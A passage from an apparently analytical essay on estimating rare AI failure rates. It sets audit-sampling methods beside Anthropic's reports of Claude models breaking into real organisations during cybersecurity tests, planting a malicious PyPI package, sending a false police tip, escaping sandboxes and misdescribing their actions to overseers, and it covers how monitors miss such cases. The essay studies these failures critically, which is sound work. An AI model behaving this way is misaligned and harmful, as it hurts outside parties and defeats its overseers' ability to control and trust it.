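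In Burgstahler and Jiambalvo's study, a large majority of auditors favoured isolating errors that seemed unique. Experience appears to help. In *The Effects of Audit Structure and Experience on Auditors' Decisions to Isolate Errors* (1997), 141 auditors from five of the six largest firms judged six errors. Auditors with more relevant experience were more likely to project the errors, as were those from firms with more structured methods. The 78 state auditors in *Investigating Error Projection Among State Auditors* (2003) tended to project systematic errors.

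Practice may have improved since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened US audit regulation. Durney, Elder and Glover, in *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling*, found larger samples, fewer accounting errors and better handling of the errors that auditors found. In Britain, the FRC's *Thematic review* (2023) found that all seven firms it examined had a method for projecting errors, but that actual audits contained poor records of the judgements behind sample sizes. ICAS, the Scottish accountants' institute, reports in its summary, *FRC’s thematic review of audit sampling*, that auditors also often picked items haphazardly instead of at random, which can bias the sample and make projections inaccurate.

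### Discovery sampling

Some failures are so serious that no rate is tolerable. An auditor looking for forged invoices can use discovery sampling, in which a single instance triggers a full investigation. The sample has to be large enough that a problem of a given size would probably show up at least once. The calculation is the one behind the rule of three, solved for the number of items instead of the rate. For a 95% chance of seeing a 1% problem,

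n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1

so the auditor needs 299 items. Rarer problems take far more.

| Share of items affected | Sample for a 95% chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

These figures are for large populations. If there are only 1,000 invoices and 10 are forged, a sample of 258 is enough. The figures also assume that the auditor recognises every forgery. An auditor who spots only 80% of them needs to sample 373 items to have the same chance of catching a forgery when 1% of the invoices are forged.

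If 1 invoice in 1,000 were forged, a sample of 299 would still catch a forgery about 26% of the time, so finding one does not mean that 1% of invoices are forged. The investigation has to establish how far the problem extends, so calling the case isolated at the outset is not a reason to skip the investigation.

### Should AI evaluators adopt the anomaly rule?

The IAASB's main reason for the rule applies at least as strongly to AI. A developer has an interest in calling a failure isolated, and can find something odd to blame in every transcript. Suppose a model deletes protected files in 1 of 10,000 runs, and the developer blames a wrong permission setting in the test environment. Under a rule like ISA 530's, the evaluator would count the failure in the failure rate until someone had shown that the setting caused it and that other runs were unaffected.

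The evaluator can do part of that work quickly by searching every log for the wrong setting and repeating the task with and without it. If 40 runs had the setting and the model deleted files in one of them, the failure rate under that condition could be as high as 11%. That would matter a great deal to customers whose permissions are wrong, so the failure remains relevant even after the evaluator finds its cause.

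The rule is harder to apply to a model than to a set of accounts. An auditor can check every invoice from 3 March, but an evaluator can't check every future use of a model. Repeated tests are a poor substitute, because it would take about 30,000 clean runs to show that the failure rate without the wrong setting is below 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator must be highly certain about all later use, no failure will qualify as an anomaly.

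Projecting errors from a sample is also less meaningful for AI tests. Auditors can do it because they sample from the accounts they want to judge, whereas test writers often choose prompts that are likely to cause trouble. Failures may also cluster, for example when several come from one supplier's faulty test environment. A company can correct one invoice without changing the others, but retraining a model to fix one failure may change how it behaves on other tasks, so the earlier runs may no longer describe it.

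These are good reasons not to copy the projection rules, but they don't weaken the case for requiring anyone who calls a failure isolated to prove it. An evaluator could still remove a false alarm, such as a harmless transcript that the grading software misread, because that was never a failure. Under ISA 530, a balance that differs only because a customer's payment was still in the post is likewise not a misstatement. A real failure would stay in the published count even after someone had explained it, and the report would list the checks that support the explanation beside it.

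## Claude's break-ins to real systems during cybersecurity tests

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later its rival Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on July 30, reports that a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems in 6 of 141,006 runs. Anthropic had an explanation ready for these failures, which it counted as three incidents because four of the six break-ins were at the same company.

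All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the tester gives the model a fictional scenario, hides a piece of text (the flag) on another machine, and asks the model to break in and retrieve it. An outside company, Irregular, built the environments. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the internet open. The prompts also did not limit where a model could look for the flag.

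In the four runs against one company, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its fictional target. It then found a real company with almost the same name and took its passwords and several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, read a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third incident, an unreleased research model's target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model scanned about 9,000 other addresses, broke into a company's application, and stopped after it recognised that the company was real.

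### Six runs in 141,006

Six failures in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, with an exact 95% interval from 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. Counting the four attacks on one company as a single failure gives 1 in 47,000, with an interval from 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000. Neither figure is a general failure rate for Claude.

Both intervals treat the failures as independent. But the four Opus 4.7 runs used the same exercise, and all of them depended on a real company happening to share a name with a fictional one. All three incidents also happened because one misunderstanding with one supplier left the environments open. In effect, Anthropic observed one faulty arrangement. Estimating how often such arrangements go wrong would require knowing how many suppliers and environments it used.

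The denominator is a bigger problem. Anthropic described the 141,006 as runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, but did not publish how many had it. A model in a properly sealed environment could not attack a real company. Six break-ins would be a rate of about 1 in 1,700 if 10,000 of the runs had open internet, but 6% if only 100 did. The rate for a single exercise is uncertain for the same reason. If Opus 4.7 attempted the exercise with the real namesake four times and attacked the real company every time, the interval for its failure rate there runs from 40% to 100%. If it made those four attacks in 400 attempts, the rate is about 1%.

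Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic for some of this information in August. In a second letter, dated September 2, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not fully answered his questions about what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The period and models matter because Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025. Models from that time may have been too weak to carry out these attacks. If so, including their runs would make the rate for newer models look lower than it is.

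Casar also asked whether anyone had noticed unusual activity in the test environments before July 23. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the break-ins, so the count depended entirely on Anthropic's own search. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted on August 31, the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 1% sample, for example, would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of the six runs.

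### The batch that the first search missed

Casar had asked about other incidents, and on September 9, a week after his second letter, Anthropic disclosed a fourth. It dated from January 2026, three months before the earliest of the others. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic staff had found another set of runs with internet access that the first search had missed.

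One of these runs involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally gave its target the same network address as another machine, so it could not reach the target or complete the exercise. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented this, and seven later attempts also failed. The model eventually broke into a machine belonging to an outside party, gathered more credentials and read one person's personal information. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' ‘biased reasoning’* notes that Irregular had built this environment too.

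Anthropic said it relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The search missed the January run because the run was in a set that nobody had searched, not because the agent misjudged it. This kind of miss is easy to overlook when testing a search. An evaluator who plants known failures among the searched transcripts learns how many of them the search catches, but learns nothing about transcripts that were left out.

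The known total rose to seven runs and four incidents. Anthropic did not publish the size of the missed set, so nobody outside the company can update the rate of 1 in 23,500.

It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training exercises, and logs from subagents, which are copies of a model that handle parts of a larger task. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

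| Runs with a break-in | Denominator | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 141,006 runs in the first search | 1 in 23,500 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |
| 7 | 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed | 1 in 1.3 million | 1 in 3.3 million to 1 in 640,000 |
| 7 | 481 million transcripts in the larger scan | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 171 million to 1 in 33 million |

The highest rate in the table is almost 3,000 times the lowest, although the numerators are nearly the same. The lowest rate is the least informative because its denominator includes about 472 million transcripts that showed no sign of internet access, which provide little evidence of what a model does when it can reach a real company. Even among the other 9.2 million, a web address in a transcript does not mean that the model had a live connection or any reason to attack someone.

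The larger scan is better evidence that Anthropic had not overlooked another serious incident, but how much less likely it makes a missed incident depends on the scan's sensitivity. The scan found all four known incidents, which is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47% (the one-sided 95% limit), and the people who designed it already knew what those four looked like.

Claude may also be an unreliable reviewer. Anthropic separately tested one of its monitors, based on Claude Opus 4.8, on the PyPI attack. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it took the environment to be simulated after reading the model's written reasoning. When that reasoning was removed, it flagged about half. The reviewer in the larger scan did catch this attack, so it was not misled in the same way, but finding out how many others it missed would require a separate check of the transcripts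 it passed.

The total of four also depends on what counts as an incident. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic treats this case separately because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### Rates under chosen circumstances

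Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. An AI system called an auditor set up capture-the-flag exercises on a simulated internet and played the people and machines the model met. The exercises could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Anthropic then counted the runs in which the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outside party's system, planting malicious software, faking an identity or deceiving someone. Out of 150 runs, apparently for each model, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Opus 5 in 31%.

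These are conditional rates, meaning that they describe how often a failure occurs once certain circumstances are present. The overall rate also depends on how common the circumstances are:

overall rate = (share of runs with the circumstances × failure rate in them) + (share without them × failure rate without them)

A very low overall rate is therefore compatible with a very high rate in particular circumstances. Suppose that models break into real systems only in circumstances like those of the replication. If they did so 82% of the time, seven such runs among the 141,006 would produce about six break-ins on average. If they did so 1% of the time, 600 such runs would produce the same number, so the rate can't be determined from the count of six alone.

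The replication does not give a failure rate for ordinary use, because that rate also depends on how often customers' tasks create these circumstances, which Anthropic says it does not know. By the same formula, Mythos 5.1's 33% would imply a severely harmful action in about 1 task in 3,000 if the circumstances arose once in every 1,000 tasks, or about 1 in 3 million if they arose once in a million. Anthropic also expects the break-in behaviour to be unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to conduct a cyberattack, and its released models have safeguards that the tests left out.

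It also notes that the auditor actively tries to provoke misbehaviour. A fixed set of exercises would probably produce lower rates. Comparisons between models are also less exact because the auditor reacts to what each model does, so the models don't face identical tests. With 150 runs per model, the exact confidence interval is about 75% to 88% for Mythos 5, 24% to 39% for Opus 5 and 26% to 41% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5 is clearly worse than the other two under this auditor, but the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 could easily be chance.

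The results are harder to interpret because the tests were simulated. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had correctly concluded that something about the situation was fake. When Mythos 5 did harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of cases. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. A model that behaves badly because it has recognised a simulation might behave well on the real internet. But this possibility is less reassuring because Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same conclusion during the PyPI attack.

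Anthropic ran two other kinds of simulation. In one, models could complete coding tasks only by probing or breaking out of a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The other was a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Model | Severely harmful action in capture-the-flag | Attempt to leave the sandbox | Attack on simulated Hugging Face |
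|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5's rate was 82%, 59% or 0%, depending on the scenario, so an average of the three would not mean much. The models' ranking also varies. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst of its released models across all the replications, but Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often. Opus 4.7, which carried out four of the seven real break-ins, has a lower rate in the capture-the-flag scenario than either of the newest models. The exercise it was given, including the unlucky choice of company name, probably explains much of its record of real break-ins.

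The zeros in the last column don't show that those models never attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38% of runs, with an error bar from about 26% to 52%, which matches a 95% Wilson interval for 19 attacks in 50 runs. If the other models also had 50 runs each, the 95% upper bound on their attack rate is about 6% by the rule of three.

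Small changes to a transcript could also change a conditional rate a lot. Anthropic replayed parts of the PyPI attack with a message reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 40% when it had taken three turns in between, and in none without a reminder. In replays of the Opus 4.7 attack, the model acted against the real company 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut this to 23%, and in those replays the model mostly read pages and data. A direct instruction from the operator cut the rate to zero.

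Anthropic's training records show a similar contrast. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes (1 in 4,000), the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that the environment was simulated. These episodes were concentrated in certain tasks that involved operating a computer or website, where the share was about 0.65% (1 in 150) early in training and 0.14% late in training. Some of these tasks could not be solved because of flaws in the environment, and several of the real incidents began the same way.

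Anthropic's pre-release tests had missed the problem for a related reason. None of them was a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signs of being simulated or real and had no solution within its scope.

### From operational failure to biased reasoning

On July 30, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the effort to make models behave as their developers intend), though it acknowledged that the two overlap. The models had been told that they had no internet access, so Anthropic said they arguably had good reason to take the real systems for simulated ones. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation.

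On August 31 Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It said it had not yet established whether the models knowingly disregarded signs that their targets were real. By September 9 it had concluded that the models showed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic regretted making such strong claims in July about what Claude believed, based only on what Claude said it believed, and attributed the mistake to its wish to disclose the incidents quickly.

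The explanations mostly concern different parts of the formula for the overall rate. The open internet connection determined how often a model had the chance to attack a real company, and the model's tendencies determined what it did with that chance. Anthropic still thinks that none of the incidents would have happened in properly sealed environments. That can be true even if the models also behaved badly, since an incident can have more than one cause. Under the auditors' anomaly rule, finding the misconfiguration would not have been enough to set the failures aside.

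The evidence for biased reasoning varies in quality. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the PyPI attack on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model clearly made that judgement about 1% of them. But the copies had not seen the prompt, which said that there was no internet access. The model in the attack had seen it and so had good reason to start out thinking that a simulation was very likely. Part of the gap may therefore reflect a reasonable use of that information.

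It is hard to say how much of the gap this explains. Suppose the odds began at 1,000 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic detail was twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Ten independent details would bring the odds to about even. The model saw far more than ten, but they were not independent, since someone who builds one realistic feature into a simulation will probably build in others.

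Experiments that held the evidence constant avoid this difficulty. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might be having real effects. The model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers when asked normally and in 27% when told the answer was a private note that the operators would not read. The evidence about the environment was the same in both cases, so something else affected the answers.

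The evidence for recklessness seems stronger. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to the PyPI plan and added signs that the internet was real, such as security certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

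Anthropic also used tools that translate the models' internal activity into text. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation contained signs that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this inconclusive because the translations can misdescribe what is happening inside the model. Many of its other figures come from AI graders, and its staff could not check all of the graders' work by hand.

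The September analysis also weakened one of the more hopeful observations from July. Anthropic had noted that its newest model, a research model, was the one that stopped when it realised its target was real. It said this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were too few to establish it. When researchers replayed that model's run from the point where it had stopped, it stopped within the next ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. They concluded that the original result might have been lucky.

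How long the model would otherwise have continued depends on whether its decisions are independent. If each stretch of ten actions had a separate 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If a model that carries on once is more likely to carry on again, it might never stop. Anthropic said it did not know which case was closer to the truth.

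Anthropic had also relied on an uncertain comparison earlier, when it chose which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one of them with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the range Anthropic had seen between past training runs, but this could not show that the two versions were equally safe. Employees found the version without the exercises more useful, and the company chose it for release. Anthropic now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake that probably contributed to the model's misbehaviour.

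### Unintended actions on ordinary websites

A month after reporting that it had found nothing else as severe, Anthropic published some milder cases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), dated October 9, groups them into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The company said the cases it had identified had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

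Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes several incidents involving real systems. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server's code and used the flaw to finish its calculations there. Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions forbade logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam.

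The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28, almost three weeks after publishing the results of its 481-million-transcript scan. The discovery does not contradict the earlier claim, which covered only cases at least as severe as the break-ins. The count of those cases can stay at four while the number of less severe ones grows. But a reader who took "no other cases of similar or worse severity" to mean no other unauthorised actions would have been wrong.

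These cases also need a different denominator. The break-ins required someone to leave the internet open by mistake, whereas many ordinary tests of web search use the live internet by design. Search Engine Journal reports that many of the new cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Calculating their rate would require the number of such tasks in which a model had web access. The four categories of behaviour do not give the number of cases either, since one category may contain a single run or hundreds.

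Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It tested its new safeguards on the reported cases, and they blocked every one. This is a useful check, but it cannot show how well the safeguards would work on behaviour nobody has found yet. The company plans to disclose more cases as it searches further.

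The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. On the day of the report, Trump administration officials said they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. Faster notification makes provisional explanations more likely, as the July report showed. Companies could reduce the risk by immediately reporting what a model did and waiting to say why until they have tested the explanation.

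### METR's investigation

By September 9 Anthropic had signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents independently. METR would have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, whom Anthropic would allow to share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks and could be extended. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026.

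METR has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work that are easy to confuse with the investigation of the hacking incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of Anthropic's August report and relied solely on that report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR's report of November 5 examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report is separate from the investigation.

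Outsiders can already examine one of the seven runs for themselves, because Anthropic released the transcript of the PyPI attack in September.

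## Very low failure rates reported by automated monitors

The break-in rate of 1 in 23,500 is high compared with some of the failure rates that Anthropic publishes for its employees' everyday use of Claude. In the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanies the model, Anthropic reports attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions, or model responses (less than 0.01%). It reports clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 1 in 500,000 (less than 0.0002%).

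In one dishonest case, an early version of the model was told to take only read-only actions but tried to post a comment on GitHub, with a message that falsely described the command as a dry run. After the system blocked the command, the model called it an accident. Anthropic saw the reported behaviours mainly in earlier versions and found no clear case of dishonesty in the final one.

No team could read enough responses to measure such low failure rates by hand, so Anthropic had another model, Claude Opus 4.6, search for failures. The company had tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before employees could use it as an agent, but those tests missed the most concerning behaviours. These emerged only during monitored use, partly because many are so rare that finding them takes a large number of transcripts.

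### What the percentages count

The card describes at least two dishonest completions, so a rate below 1 in 500,000 implies more than a million completions in total. For the exact upper confidence limit to also be below 1 in 500,000, the total would have to be about 3.6 million. Anthropic may well have had that many, but readers can't check because the card does not give the number of completions the monitors checked.

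A rate per completion also looks much lower than a rate per task, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions on one task. If it produces 200, and each failed task contains one failure, then a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 completions is the same as 1 in 50 tasks.

The rate also varies widely between circumstances. Mythos Preview tried to get around restrictions most often when it lacked access that it needed or when a fault blocked its work. If such situations made up 1 in 1,000 completions and accounted for all the attempts, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean a rate of 10% in those situations. Rates were also higher in training, where the model tried to bypass network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and expanded its access in other ways in about 0.2%.

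According to Anthropic's risk update for the model, one monitor checked 25% of certain exchanges in which the model used tools, but only 0.2% of some other traffic. Each failure found therefore represents 4 failures in the first group and 500 in the second. Combining the samples without weighting them would give a rate that describes neither kind of traffic. The card does not say whether its percentages account for this.

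Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one later model, again puts attempts to get around restrictions below 0.01% of monitored completions, and attempts to launch other agents without permission checks below 0.001%. These figures can't show whether the later model behaves better, because two rates reported as "below 0.01%" could be 0.009% and 0.0005%, and either model could have the higher one.

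The categories differ too. In one case, a check required the user's approval before a deletion, and the later model supplied a quotation the user had never written. That seems at least as dishonest as the false dry run, but the later card counts it as working around a restriction. The later figures also cover evaluation transcripts, most of which the earlier monitoring left out.

### Correcting for false flags

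Suppose a million transcripts contain 10 true failures. A monitor with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 9 of the failures and about 1,000 clean transcripts. Only 9 of the about 1,009 flags, or 0.9%, are real failures.

An evaluator who knows how often a monitor errs can, in principle, work back from the number of flags to the number of failures. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, here 99.9%. If the failure rate is r, the flag rate is

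r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

r = (flag rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.001009 + 0.999 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.000009 ÷ 0.899, which is 1 in 100,000. The correction recovers the 10 failures, but only because the evaluator used exactly the right false positive rate. The table shows the results for the same 1,009 flags when the evaluator's estimate of that rate is slightly wrong.

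| False positive rate the evaluator uses | Estimated failures per million |
|---|---|
| 0.090% | 121 |
| 0.099% | 21 |
| 0.100% (correct) | 10 |
| 0.101% | −1 |
| 0.110% | −101 |

If the evaluator believes the monitor's false positive rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, the estimated number of failures is twelve times too high. An equal error in the other direction makes the estimate negative. Estimating the number of failures to within 50% would require knowing the false positive rate to within 4.5 per million, which would take about 190 million clean transcripts.

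Even knowing the false positive rate exactly would not be enough, because the number of false flags varies by chance from one set of a million transcripts to the next. The standard deviation is about 32, more than three times the number of true flags. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate would run from about −59 to 79 failures.

Estimating a failure rate is harder with Anthropic's monitors than with this imaginary one. The versions in use when Anthropic published the risk update flagged 1% and 1.2% of internal traffic, and almost all of those flags must have been false if the published failure rates are roughly right. The correction is useful for common failures. If a model cheats in half its runs, using a false positive rate of 0.09% instead of 0.1% changes the estimate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

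### What human review can and cannot fix

Once people have read all 1,009 flagged transcripts and confirmed 9 failures, the monitor's false positive rate no longer affects the estimate. Dividing 9 by the monitor's sensitivity of 90% gives an estimate of 10 failures in total. If the sensitivity is really 80%, the estimate is about 11, so a small error in the sensitivity changes it little. But if the monitor catches only 9% of failures, the estimate should be 100, and nothing in the flagged transcripts would reveal the other 91.

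Review also takes time. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 cases a week, so the 1,009 flags in the example would take them about 20 weeks. The company therefore uses a second automated stage that discards 95% of one monitor's flags. At that rate, about 50 transcripts would remain in the example.

The second stage can discard real failures too. Anthropic tested it by planting five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise in a day's traffic, and it surfaced four. The exact 95% interval for four out of five runs from 28% to 99.5%. Given that interval, if the first stage catches 90% of failures and researchers confirm 7, the true number could be from 8 to 27, before allowing for chance variation in the 7. The second stage also missed two real incidents in which Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but the second stage passed neither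 to a researcher. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrates on behaviour that could lead to greater harm. Anthropic also changes the filters regularly without measuring how many failures they discard.

When a monitor flags 1% of traffic and a later stage removes 95% of those flags, 0.05% of traffic remains flagged. That is 250 times the 0.0002% that Anthropic reports for clear dishonesty, so the published figure depends heavily on further sorting. The card attributes the figure to the automated pipeline and does not give the number of cases a person confirmed.

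Sensitivity also depends on which failures the evaluator uses to measure it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged 100% of a set of artificial transcripts showing dangerous behaviour, but only 5 of 7 real internal transcripts that involved reckless behaviour or a security risk. The interval for 5 out of 7 is 29% to 96%. An earlier version had flagged 92% of the artificial set and 6 of the 7 real transcripts. The monitor appears to have improved on the artificial set, and its apparent decline on the real set is a difference of one transcript. Real examples may also lead evaluators to overestimate sensitivity, because they include only failures that somebody noticed.

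Clustering affects intervals for sensitivity too. If five people wrote all the planted cases, an evaluator should account for the similarity between cases by the same author and replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.78, the value from a t distribution with four degrees of freedom.

In its work on cheating, the UK AI Security Institute sensibly checks its monitor against examples that staff identified by hand, and tells readers to treat the resulting rates as lower-bound estimates because the monitor may miss some cases.

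### Looking for missed failures

Suppose people check the monitor by reading 3,000 random transcripts that it did not flag, and they find no failures. By the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 of the unflagged transcripts could still be failures. In a set of a million, that would be about 1,000 missed failures, compared with the 9 that the monitor flagged. The monitor's sensitivity could therefore still be below 1%.

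To show that the monitor missed no more than about 10 failures, people would have to read 300,000 unflagged transcripts without finding a failure. At five minutes each, this would take one person more than 12 years of full-time work. Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours checking transcripts from training and automated tests by hand, and chose a substantial minority of them at random or by other methods that did not use a model's scores. They found few important misses. This gives some reassurance about common failures, but almost none about a behaviour that occurs once in 500,000 completions.

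Planting known failures makes much better use of readers' time, because the evaluator does not have to search for rare cases. If the pipeline catches all 29 planted failures, its sensitivity for failures of that kind is above 90% with 95% confidence. If it misses one, the evaluator needs 46 planted failures to support the same claim. The planted cases should go through every stage, including the human readers, who should not know which ones they are. The results apply only to real failures that resemble the planted ones. Planting also can't test transcripts that were left out of the search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in that the company's first scan missed because it was in a batch the scan didn't cover.

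Another method is to read more of the transcripts that look suspicious. Monitors can usually give each transcript a score, and misses are likely to have scores just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose a monitor missed 100 failures in a million transcripts, with 90 of them among the 9,000 highest-scoring unflagged transcripts and 10 among the other 990,000. A random sample of 3,000 unflagged transcripts would have a 74% chance of containing no failures. If people instead read 2,000 of the 9,000 and 1,000 of the rest, they would find about 20 failures.

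Each of those 20 failures represents 4.5, because the readers saw 2,000 of the 9,000 transcripts. The estimate is therefore 90, with an interval from about 55 to 140. However, this method sets a weaker upper limit on failures among the low-scoring transcripts. If readers find none in 1,000 of those 990,000 transcripts, there could still be nearly 3,000, while the random sample would have limited the total to about 1,000. An evaluator who suspects that the monitor cannot detect some kind of failure should reserve more of the reading time for low-scoring transcripts.

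A second, separate search can also help estimate how many failures the monitor missed. Suppose the monitor finds 9 failures, employees report 8, and 6 appear on both lists. The monitor caught 6 of the employees' 8, so its sensitivity is about 75%, and the total is about 9 ÷ 0.75 = 12. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The method assumes that the two searches are independent. If both mainly find blatant failures, the lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Outside testers can run a search that misses different kinds of failures. One of Anthropic's partners caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its sandbox, and then found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same weakness.

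Anthropic's later card accepts that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of test investigations to characterise well.

### When two low rates differ

A small difference between two low failure rates may be due to chance. If two models have the same true failure rate and complete the same number of runs, each failure is equally likely to come from either model. The table shows how uneven the split between them must be before it would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. As long as failures are rare, the number of runs does not affect these thresholds.

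| Failures by one model | Fewest failures by the other for a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 23 |

The later card includes a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 2,800 per model. Two attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would happen 45% of the time, so Anthropic is right to say that the difference is indistinguishable from noise.

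The two successes against Fable 5.1 came from two scenarios, while the five against Opus 5 all came from one. Opus 5 therefore looks worse if we count successful attempts, but better if we count the scenarios that produced them. Attempts cluster by scenario, much as fingerprint comparisons cluster by examiner, so 2,800 attempts contain much less information than 2,800 independent ones would.

Larger differences can meet the threshold in the table even when successes are counted by scenario. In a separate browser test with 110 scenarios, attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1 and 0.28% against Claude Sonnet 5. These successes came from 10 scenarios and 2 scenarios respectively, which just meets the threshold. But safeguards had passed some of Fable 5.1's requests to older models, and those requests accounted for 21 of its 29 successful attacks, so the result describes the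 whole system better than the new model alone.

In November 2026 Anthropic published results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The figures in the last column are calculated as if the scenarios were 1,800 independent trials per model.

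| Model | Rate | Difference from Mythos 5.2, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | |
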